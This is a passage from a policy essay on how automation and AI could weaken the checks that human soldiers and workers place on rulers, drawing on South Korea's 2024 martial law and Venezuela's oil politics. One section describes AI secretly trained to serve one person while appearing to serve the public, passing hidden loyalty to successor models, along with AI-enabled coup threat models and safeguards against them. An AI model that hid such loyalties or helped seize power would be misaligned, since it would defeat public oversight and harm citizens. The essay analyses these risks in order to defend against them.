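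Yoon goes further and says he meant martial law only as a warning. If so, the night would be weak evidence about whether soldiers obey, because he never seriously asked them to close the Assembly. Both courts rejected this defence, since a warning would not have required him to blockade the building or have anyone dragged out of it.

The public's role is the hardest to measure. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to both citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The two probably reinforced each other, since a crowd in the way gives a reluctant soldier a better excuse to stand still. The vote could also work only if people respected it. In 1952 an earlier president ignored a similar vote, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

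People who say they refused orders may be trying to stay out of prison, so their accounts call for some caution. The police chief's lawyers listed three acts of defiance, including his refusal to detain lawmakers (Asia Business Daily). He was still sentenced to 12 years in prison because his officers had blocked the gates.

One special prosecutor decided not to charge Colonel Cho because his response had been passive or amounted to refusal. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, a second indicted him in August 2026, arguing that he had sent troops with batons towards the Assembly and had not withdrawn them after the order to remove lawmakers. Cho says he held his men back on purpose. He may have obeyed at first and then stalled once he understood what the order was for.

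### The trials

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. In February 2026 the trial court sentenced him to life in prison and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years. It acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they shared the aim of overturning the constitutional order, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains. In September the same court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison, with Yeo receiving the longest term (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

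Only one of Yoon's sentences was final by early December 2026, a seven-year term for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeals court gave him 23 years for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 on the appeal against his life sentence, and prosecutors want the death penalty (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

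These prison sentences give the next general a strong reason to refuse. The indictment of Colonel Cho gives other colonels a reason to refuse openly and at once, although it could also persuade them that stalling earns no credit. Prison does not deter a machine, so once machines replace soldiers, the threat of prison can deter only the people who command, build or modify them.

### Why rulers have to bargain with armies

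Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) analyses the same dependence in dictatorships. A dictator who faces an angry public may need soldiers to repress it. He has to give them weapons, money and organisation, which they can then use against him. Soldiers who know they are indispensable ask for larger budgets, freedom from civilian control or a say in policy. A dictator who refuses risks a coup.

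Svolik expects soldiers to intervene openly most often when the threat from the public is moderate. A ruler facing a small threat can manage without them, and one facing an overwhelming threat gives them what they want, so they have no need to intervene. The people who supply force get a share of power in return, and North and colleagues describe a dominant coalition in the same way.

An elected president usually needs soldiers less than a dictator does, because he can rely on votes. But if he tries to stay in power by force, he faces the same problem as a dictator, because his soldiers can demand something in return for obeying, or refuse because they think the order is wrong. Dragu and Polborn's argument that well-known laws help officials expect one another to refuse applies here too.

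A ruler would not have to bargain with machines that always obeyed. Some of the soldiers' bargaining power might pass to the companies and technicians who maintain the machines, but there are far fewer of these than soldiers, so a ruler could watch, pay or replace them more easily.

### Ten units and nine needed

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a president has ten units and needs at least nine to seize power. Each unit refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others. He succeeds if all ten obey or if exactly one refuses:

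0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.107 + 0.268 ≈ 0.38.

So he has a 38 percent chance, even though each unit is 80 percent likely to obey. Now suppose that machines which always obey replace eight of the units. He needs only one of the two remaining human units, and fails only if both refuse:

1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

The table gives the steps in between, and adds a more defiant army in which each human unit refuses half the time.

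| Machine units | Human units | Success if each human unit refuses 20% of the time | Success if each refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 38% | 1% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 66% | 11% |
| 6 | 4 | 82% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 96% | 75% |

With nine machine units, the president could not fail. Far fewer can undo the protection that even a very reluctant army provides. A president can achieve part of the same effect without machines by promoting loyal officers. If that halved the refusal rate from 20 to 10 percent, his chance of success with ten human units would rise from 38 to 74 percent.

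The result depends heavily on the assumption that he needs nearly all ten units. If five were enough, he would succeed more than 99 percent of the time with an all-human force, and machines would barely improve his chances.

Real units also watch one another. Suppose they all decide alike, with a 20 percent chance that all ten refuse and an 80 percent chance that all ten obey. The president's chance is then 80 percent instead of 38. Refusal now involves every unit, but it stops him less often because he no longer faces ten separate chances of it. With eight machines his chance would still be 80 percent, since two human units refusing together would leave him one short of the nine he needs. If he needed only five units, shared decisions would lower his chance with an all-human force from 99 to 80 percent.

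Agreement about the law therefore helps mainly by making each unit more likely to refuse a plainly illegal order. If such an order raised each human unit's refusal rate from 20 to 50 percent, the president's chance of success with an all-human force would fall from 38 to 1 percent.

Designers could also build machines to refuse unlawful orders. If all eight machines run the same software, they will probably all refuse or all obey. If the software refuses with probability *s*, the president succeeds with probability 0.96 × (1 − *s*). The software has to refuse at least 61 percent of the time to protect the country as well as ten ordinary human units did. If it refuses 99 percent of the time, the president's chance of success is about 1 percent, and the machines are a much better safeguard than the soldiers they replaced.

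Soldiers have often failed to refuse orders to use force against civilians. After South Korea's previous declaration of martial law, in 1980, soldiers killed many civilians in Gwangju. Replacing soldiers with machines could make a country safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether the machines refuse such orders and who can change their software.

### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

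*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three risks.

The first is that AI systems could be loyal to a single leader, which is the case in the calculation above. A head of state could press for military systems that put his commands above the law, and competition with other countries could lead an army to adopt them before proper safeguards existed. Even without weapons, obedient AI in government offices could monitor people, censor them and target opponents. Protests and strikes might also lose their force. Once in power, the leader could replace even the supporters who had helped him, so he would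 not have to share his rents with a coalition.

Someone who controls the development of an AI system might also train it to serve him secretly while it appears to serve the public. Davidson and colleagues think senior people at AI companies are the most likely to do this, especially if AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed. A compromised system could then help build the next one and pass on its hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made models that concealed their real goals until they could act on them. These experiments show that hidden behaviour is possible, but they are far from showing that it could survive years of military testing by people looking for it.

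The third risk is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If one company or government office pulled far ahead, its leaders could have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers while everyone else had none. They could use them for propaganda, political strategy or finding gaps in constitutional law, which would help with a gradual closure like Hungary's as well as a coup. Rivalry among today's frontier AI firms makes this less likely for now, but Davidson and colleagues expect a lead to grow quickly once AI does most AI research.

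All three risks depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and the first two also depend on armies and governments choosing to rely on it. Davidson and colleagues also leave open how many leaders would want to seize power. But history has enough examples of such leaders, and the case for acting early does not require them to be common. Yoon's attempt is useful evidence because few people expected it in a rich democracy, and because it failed partly due to the kind of human hesitation that automation would remove.

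### How far automation has gone

No country is known to have an army or police force that could operate without people. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, but people were operating these machines remotely, and remote operators can still refuse orders.

The United States has allowed more autonomy in weapons than it has used. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that weapons leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now insists that AI suppliers such as Anthropic allow any lawful use, so the limits on autonomy depend heavily on the law and the department's own rules.

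Police forces use drones and robots mostly to watch, search and deal with bombs. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but public anger led them to reverse the decision a week later. The supervisors could still refuse because the city's police were not yet using robots that way.

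Closing a parliament also differs from destroying a target. Yoon's troops had to pass through a crowd, search a large building and remove lawmakers without starting a massacre that might have turned the rest of the army against him. No army has publicly shown that its machines could do this without soldiers. The closest thing to an automated police force today is software that identifies people, which lets fewer officers watch many more citizens.

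### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese government purchases of facial recognition software with local unrest. They found the purchases by searching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. In the quarter after unrest in an area, its local government bought significantly more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

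It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places that expect unrest buy more equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how common protests are and which officials cannot control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, although areas that bought more of it may also have policed protest more harshly in other ways.

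The government's purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won such contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for private customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can support each other. Their finding weakens the hope that a government that restricts political competition will soon fall behind in technology.

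The study is much better evidence about dictatorships than about democracies. Chinese police can punish people for protesting, and no independent court or opposition party can stop them, so people have reason to fear being identified. In a democracy, the same cameras might not reduce protest if the courts protected the people identified. The study's counts of unrest also rely on news reports, which could miss protests that censors hide.

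Those protections could disappear after the cameras are in place. Even so, facial recognition might not have saved Yoon's decree. People who ran to the Assembly that night would have feared being identified only if they expected him to stay in power long enough to punish them. Surveillance is more useful for keeping an opposition from organising over months or years than for clearing a crowd in an evening.

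### Safeguards on automated force

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. In the ten-unit example, suppose the machines' software refuses an unlawful order half the time. With one supplier for all eight machines, the president succeeds 48 percent of the time. With two suppliers, each providing four machines whose software decides independently of the other's, he needs both groups to obey, so his chance falls to 24 percent.

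But several suppliers can also make things worse. If four units were enough to seize power, either supplier's machines would be enough, and the president's chance would rise from 50 percent with one supplier to 75 percent with two. Davidson and colleagues note that historical coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Buying from several companies therefore works only when combined with another of their proposals, that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The suppliers also have to be independent, because two companies that build on the same model could share a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

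The law could also require the legislature's consent before the government used a large automated force inside the country. South Korea's Assembly could end martial law only after it had begun, so its members had to get into the chamber before soldiers could stop them. If the machines stayed inactive until the legislature approved their use, a president would gain nothing by blocking the doors. The rule would need an exception for invasions, when waiting for a vote could be disastrous, and a president could invent an emergency to exploit it. Yoon's drone flights suggest that some would try. It would reduce that danger if the machines stopped after a short period of emergency use unless legislators voted to extend it. None of this would help if the president's party controlled the legislature and did what he wanted.

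Building AI to follow the law is the most direct substitute for a soldier's conscience, but the law is often unclear. The police chief's lawyers pointed out that martial law unfolded over about three hours, while the Constitutional Court took months to rule on it. Still, the hardest legal question was whether Yoon could declare martial law at all. It was much easier to see that soldiers must not drag lawmakers out of a vote. Designers could give machines a short list of acts to refuse no matter who gives the order, and make them ask a court or another independent body about any other acts.

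Law-following machines would do much less against a government that changes the law first. In July 1932 Papen took over the Prussian police with a decree that bore the president's signature, and a machine that checked for the signature would have obeyed him. Most of Orbán's measures were also legal by the time officials carried them out. This safeguard therefore works better against a sudden attempt like Yoon's than against gradual closure, which has become more common. It also depends on who can alter the software, because a defence ministry that can change the list of forbidden acts overnight can remove any limit on its own orders.

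The last proposal is to give legislators, courts, auditors and opposition parties AI as capable as the government's. They could use it to inspect military software for hidden loyalties, track unusual orders and purchases, and answer propaganda quickly. South Korea's lawmakers had no such help, but phones and live broadcasts let them gather and tell the public what was happening. Equal access would protect that kind of advantage, but it would not match the government's force, because a parliament with an excellent AI adviser still can't stop an armed robot. Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse the most dangerous capabilities, so it would have to exclude some of those capabilities or be closely supervised.

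Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. That is a strong reason to adopt them before anyone can benefit from their absence. A party that may lose the next election has reason to limit what a president can do with automated forces, since a rival could soon hold the office.

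## Venezuela's oil, and governments that no longer need workers' taxes

Most open access orders depend on workers' taxes, which gives their governments a reason not to damage the economy through favouritism. Oil can remove much of this reason, because a state can sell it abroad while employing relatively few people. Taxes on AI might do the same if AI produced most of a country's output. In Venezuela, oil income helped a government stay in power after it lost the support of the main business organisations and thousands of its most skilled workers.

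### A democracy built on shared oil money

Venezuela's main parties founded its democracy in 1958 with the Punto Fijo pact. According to Human Rights Watch's *Political Discrimination*, the two dominant parties divided state jobs, contracts and services between them for decades. Oil paid for much of this, but millions of poor people outside the public sector got little. Elections were competitive, yet a person needed the right party ties to get a government job. Venezuela therefore had important features of a limited access order long before Hugo Chávez came to power, which makes it better evidence of what oil allows a ruler to do than of how open access orders end.

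The arrangement became harder to sustain as the economy declined. Output per worker fell by 32 percent between 1978 and 1998 (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009, *The Price of Political Opposition*). Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. He had promised to end the old parties' system of exclusion.

### The oil strike and the dismissals

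Chávez soon passed 49 laws, including a land reform and a higher tax on the state oil company, PDVSA. Business and labour organisations responded with protests and one-day strikes. In April 2002 military officers removed him, but his supporters in the military restored him two days later. That December his opponents began a nationwide strike that brought the economy to a standstill for two months. Many of PDVSA's managers and engineers joined, which threatened the government's main source of income.

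Unlike Wolfgang Kapp in 1920, Chávez could replace enough of the people who refused to work for him. His government restarted the oil industry with loyal staff and the army's help, then fired more than 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the workforce. It also ordered private oil companies not to hire them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor*. Officials said the strikers had wanted to overthrow the president, but the UN's International Labour Organization found that they had taken part in legitimate strike activity.

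Rising oil prices let the government withstand the loss of these workers. World prices more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2012, so a country whose output had halved would still have earned twice as much. The revenue also let the government drive away investors. In 2007, according to the trade magazine JPT, Chávez told foreign oil companies to accept minority stakes in ventures that PDVSA controlled or leave the country. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their place in Venezuela's oil industry.

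### The price of signing a petition

Under Venezuela's 1999 constitution, 20 percent of voters could force a recall election by signing a petition. Chávez's opponents organised three petitions in 2002 and 2003, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The third led to a vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 percent.

Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, published the signers' names on his website, officially so that people could check for forgeries. Government supporters then built Maisanta, a database of all 12.4 million registered voters. It showed whether each person had signed the third petition and whether they took part in certain government social programmes.

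Some officials used these lists to decide who deserved a job or a contract. In 2004 a state agency ended its contract with a cooperative that had made school uniforms for it since 2001, and explained in a letter that people who signed against the president "cannot now claim to deserve the benefits". At a government banking agency, a list rated employees from 1 for firm Chávez supporters to 6 for "radical political opposition", and the agency dismissed more than 80 people. Human Rights Watch also notes reports that private employers used the lists against Chávez's supporters. In April 2005, a year after complaints about the Tascón list had begun, Chávez told employers to "bury" it.

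Hsieh and colleagues used Maisanta to measure what signers lost. The national household survey records people's jobs and earnings, but the researchers could not match it to the database by name. Instead, they matched people by parish, date of birth and sex, which they inferred from first names in the database. The average parish had 25,000 inhabitants, so few people shared all three. The resulting sample had 145,937 people, and the researchers gave extra weight to parishes where fewer matches succeeded.

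The table shows how signers' position changed relative to non-signers, compared with 1997 to 2002.

| Outcome | 2003–2004 | 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, signers of any petition | no change | −5% |
| Earnings, signers of the third petition | −3% | −9% |
| Earnings, signers of only the first or second | +3% | +1% |
| Chance of having a job | no change | −1.5 points |
| Chance of working in the public sector | −0.6 points | −1.7 points |
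| Chance of working in the informal sector | +2.1 points | +2.8 points |

This is strong evidence of retaliation. People who signed only the earlier petitions lost nothing. Their names had also been public, but Maisanta did not mark them as signers. The mass dismissals at PDVSA are unlikely to explain the fall in earnings, because they came in early 2003 and most of the fall came two years later. However, signers had begun moving into informal work before the recall vote, which could reflect early use of the Tascón list or something unrelated to the petitions. The published version, *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), reports a slightly smaller loss of employment, 1.3 points, and the same 5 percent loss of earnings.

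The 2009 version also estimates that pushing people into worse jobs cost Venezuela about 3.4 percent of its output. About a third of adults in the survey had signed, and Hsieh and colleagues doubled the signers' lost wages because they assumed that employers lost as much as workers did. That assumption makes the estimate very rough. Even if the estimate is right, a government that taxed output at 30 percent would lose revenue worth only about 1 percent of output, which a government with growing oil income could bear.

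### Whether oil makes governments less democratic

Political scientists disagree about how far other countries resemble Venezuela. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less say in government, and also pays for stronger security forces.

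Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other countries for much older reasons. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. They followed countries over time, some from 1800, and found that rising oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and began to keep profits that foreign companies had taken. If they are right, the political effect of AI wealth will depend heavily on who collects it.

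Norway is the standard exception. It had been a stable democracy with a capable, fairly honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Their finding is encouraging for rich democracies that expect an AI boom. However, oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, compared with 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, so Norway's experience doesn't show whether its democracy would survive if the government no longer needed workers' taxes.

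Some autocrats with oil money do look after their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's people became healthier without gaining the right to remove their ruler, so welfare spending is a poor measure of open access.

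### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the theory of the resource curse to AI that can replace most workers. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that wants tax revenue from engineers has to provide schools, courts and enough freedom for new firms to grow. If AI companies supplied the revenue instead, the government would gain much less from providing them.

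They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run their armies and offices. AI could keep improving and take over that work too.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone plans to take power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it to keep up with other countries. As citizens contribute less in taxes, labour and military service, governments lose less by restricting their rights. Companies that AI makes richer can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace still more people.

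Kulveit and colleagues ultimately worry that AI systems, rather than a human elite, could end up directing the economy and the state. A reversion to limited access would require much less. Rulers would only need to find that they gained more from restricting people's rights than they lost in revenue.

### When closing the economy would pay

Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its government takes 30 percent in tax. The ruler could gain 4 a year in rents by reserving markets for his supporters. But this would destroy 20 percent of the output that depends on free workers, meaning people who can choose their jobs, start firms and criticise bad decisions. If *L* is the output that depends on free workers, reserving markets would cost the ruler 0.3 × 0.2 × *L*, or 0.06*L*, in lost tax.

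| Output that depends on free workers | Output destroyed | Tax lost | Ruler's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| 66.7 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 2.4 | +1.6 |

Closure becomes profitable for a government when *L* falls below about 67. Workers would still produce most of the country's output at that point, so a government could profit from closure while still depending heavily on them.

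Closure could also become profitable even if workers produce as much as before. Suppose they still produce 90, but AI raises total output to 300 and the rents from closure grow in proportion, from 4 to 12. Closure still costs the ruler 5.4 in tax, so the ruler's net gain is now 6.6.

These figures cover only money. A ruler who expected to lose the next election if he closed the economy might keep it open even when closing it would be more profitable, and one who feared prison might close it at a loss.

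### Would AI output survive closure?

The calculation assumes that closure does no harm to the output of AI. Suppose instead that it destroys a share *d* of that output. When workers account for 40 and AI for 60, the lost tax is

0.3 × (0.2 × 40 + 60*d*) = 2.4 + 18*d*.

This reaches 4 when *d* is about 0.09. Closure would therefore stop paying if it destroyed just 9 percent of what AI produced.

Venezuela's oil output fell from 3 million barrels a day in 1998 to about a third of that twenty years later, according to GEO ExPro's *Before the collapse in oil production, Venezuela saw another collapse*. The Baker Institute, a research centre at Rice University, reports that firing most of PDVSA's managers and technical experts left the company with limited ability to operate. The industry depended heavily on its workers, even though it seemed to need few of them. The dismissals were only one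 cause of the decline. PE Media Network's *Venezuela feels the heat* also blames the government for taking too much money out of PDVSA and scaring off investors, and adds the fall in oil prices in 2014 and American sanctions in 2019.

But the damage came too slowly to restrain the government. Monaldi (2015), in *The Impact of the Decline in Oil Prices*, notes that after a decade of unusually good conditions, Venezuela was already in economic trouble before prices fell in 2014. Chávez had died in office in 2013, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in power through the worst of the collapse. A ruler may close an economy because someone else will have to live with the consequences, which can last. Rebuilding the oil industry could take as much as $100 billion, and recruiters told the Latin Times that finding enough skilled people might be harder than finding the money.

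AI companies today are at least as vulnerable to political interference as PDVSA was. They rely on a small number of researchers who could move abroad, on imported chips, and on investors who expect courts to protect them. If a government seized a data centre and the suppliers and engineers left, the equipment would soon be outdated. This dependence helps deter seizure, but the deterrent would weaken if AI could maintain its own data centres and do its own research. Political repression also does not necessarily stop AI from advancing, as China's facial recognition industry shows.

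Closure might also reduce output by harming everyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025), an essay from Oxford's economics department, describes a world in which people stop learning skills because they cannot compete with machines. Total output could then shrink. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

In his scenario, a smaller economy would leave a ruler less to tax, but the elite could get what it wanted from AI and robots, so it might not care that the rest of the economy had collapsed. The prospect of losing tax revenue from free workers restrains only rulers who still need that revenue to buy something they want.

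### Owners, voters and expropriation

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of the rentier state concerns governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. A typical Gulf state owns its oil, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike.

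This is a good reason not to treat every tax on AI as a new kind of oil revenue. But such a tax protects open access only if ownership is widespread. If five companies paid most of it, the government would need their cooperation and could get it by protecting them from competitors, which would closely resemble the bargain inside a dominant coalition.

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to prevent this. People who lost their jobs would demand a share of the new wealth, and once they had it they would remain the economy's main customers. Ownership of AI would also spread. Even if a single company owned all of it, a majority could vote to tax that company heavily or expropriate it. A democratic leader needs about half the voters, and winning that many costs less with public services than with private favours. A leader who divides a budget of 30 among 51 supporters can give each about 0.6, while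 one who needs only five supporters can give each 6.

Those figures also explain why a leader might prefer to need only five. The argument depends on elections continuing to decide who governs, and a ruler with an independent income might try to change that. Goldstein and Salib answer that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming so dominant. These institutions have often worked, but in countries where the government also needed its citizens' labour and taxes, so their record cannot show how well they would work without that need.

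Expropriation is also dangerous. Venezuelans elected Chávez repeatedly, and his takeovers had considerable popular support. But the takeovers gave control of more jobs and contracts to officials who could check a list of petition signers. If voters put a country's AI under state ownership, the state would have the kind of income that Gulf rulers have. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics could be very different with one government-owned AI system than with several competing companies or many cheap models.

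They also question whether AI will make human labour worthless. Customers may prefer a human teacher or nurse, and even if AI were better at every job, using it where it is most valuable might leave other well-paid work for people. In that case *L* would stay high and closure would remain expensive. But they accept that wages could fall if AI competed with people for scarce resources they need to live.

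### How far governments still depend on workers

American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. This figure understates how much the economy depends on them, because most of the remaining 40 percent goes to the owners of factories, offices and software that would earn little if nobody came to work. The share of output that depends on workers is probably much closer to the 90 in the first example than to 60.

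Tax figures show a similar dependence. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment provided about 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in the United Kingdom. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching this mix of taxes, because a shift towards the pattern in oil states would be a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

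The leading AI companies are still far too small for taxes on them to replace workers' taxes. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $45 billion a year in May 2026. A 30 percent tax on that revenue would raise $13.5 billion a year, less than 0.3 percent of the US government's roughly $5 trillion in annual revenue. Companies that use AI could add much more to the tax base, but so far most of them also employ people.

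Governments would probably run short of money before they stopped needing workers' taxes. Dorrell cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that American taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of labour but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. As a rough illustration, suppose those rates applied to a total income of 100. If workers earn 60 and owners 40, the government collects 15 + 2 = 17. If workers' earnings fall to 40 and owners' rise to 60, it collects 10 + 3 = 13. Its revenue falls by almost a quarter just as more people need help, and workers still provide 77 percent of it.

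Such a shortage would force governments to find new taxes. *Position* (2026) recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A token tax could pay for benefits, but it would also shift the source of the government's income from workers to AI, the change *Position* warns about. The risk would be smaller if the tax applied to every company at the same published rate and if many people owned shares in those companies. A government that instead negotiated payments with a few AI firms would have a reason to protect them from new competitors.
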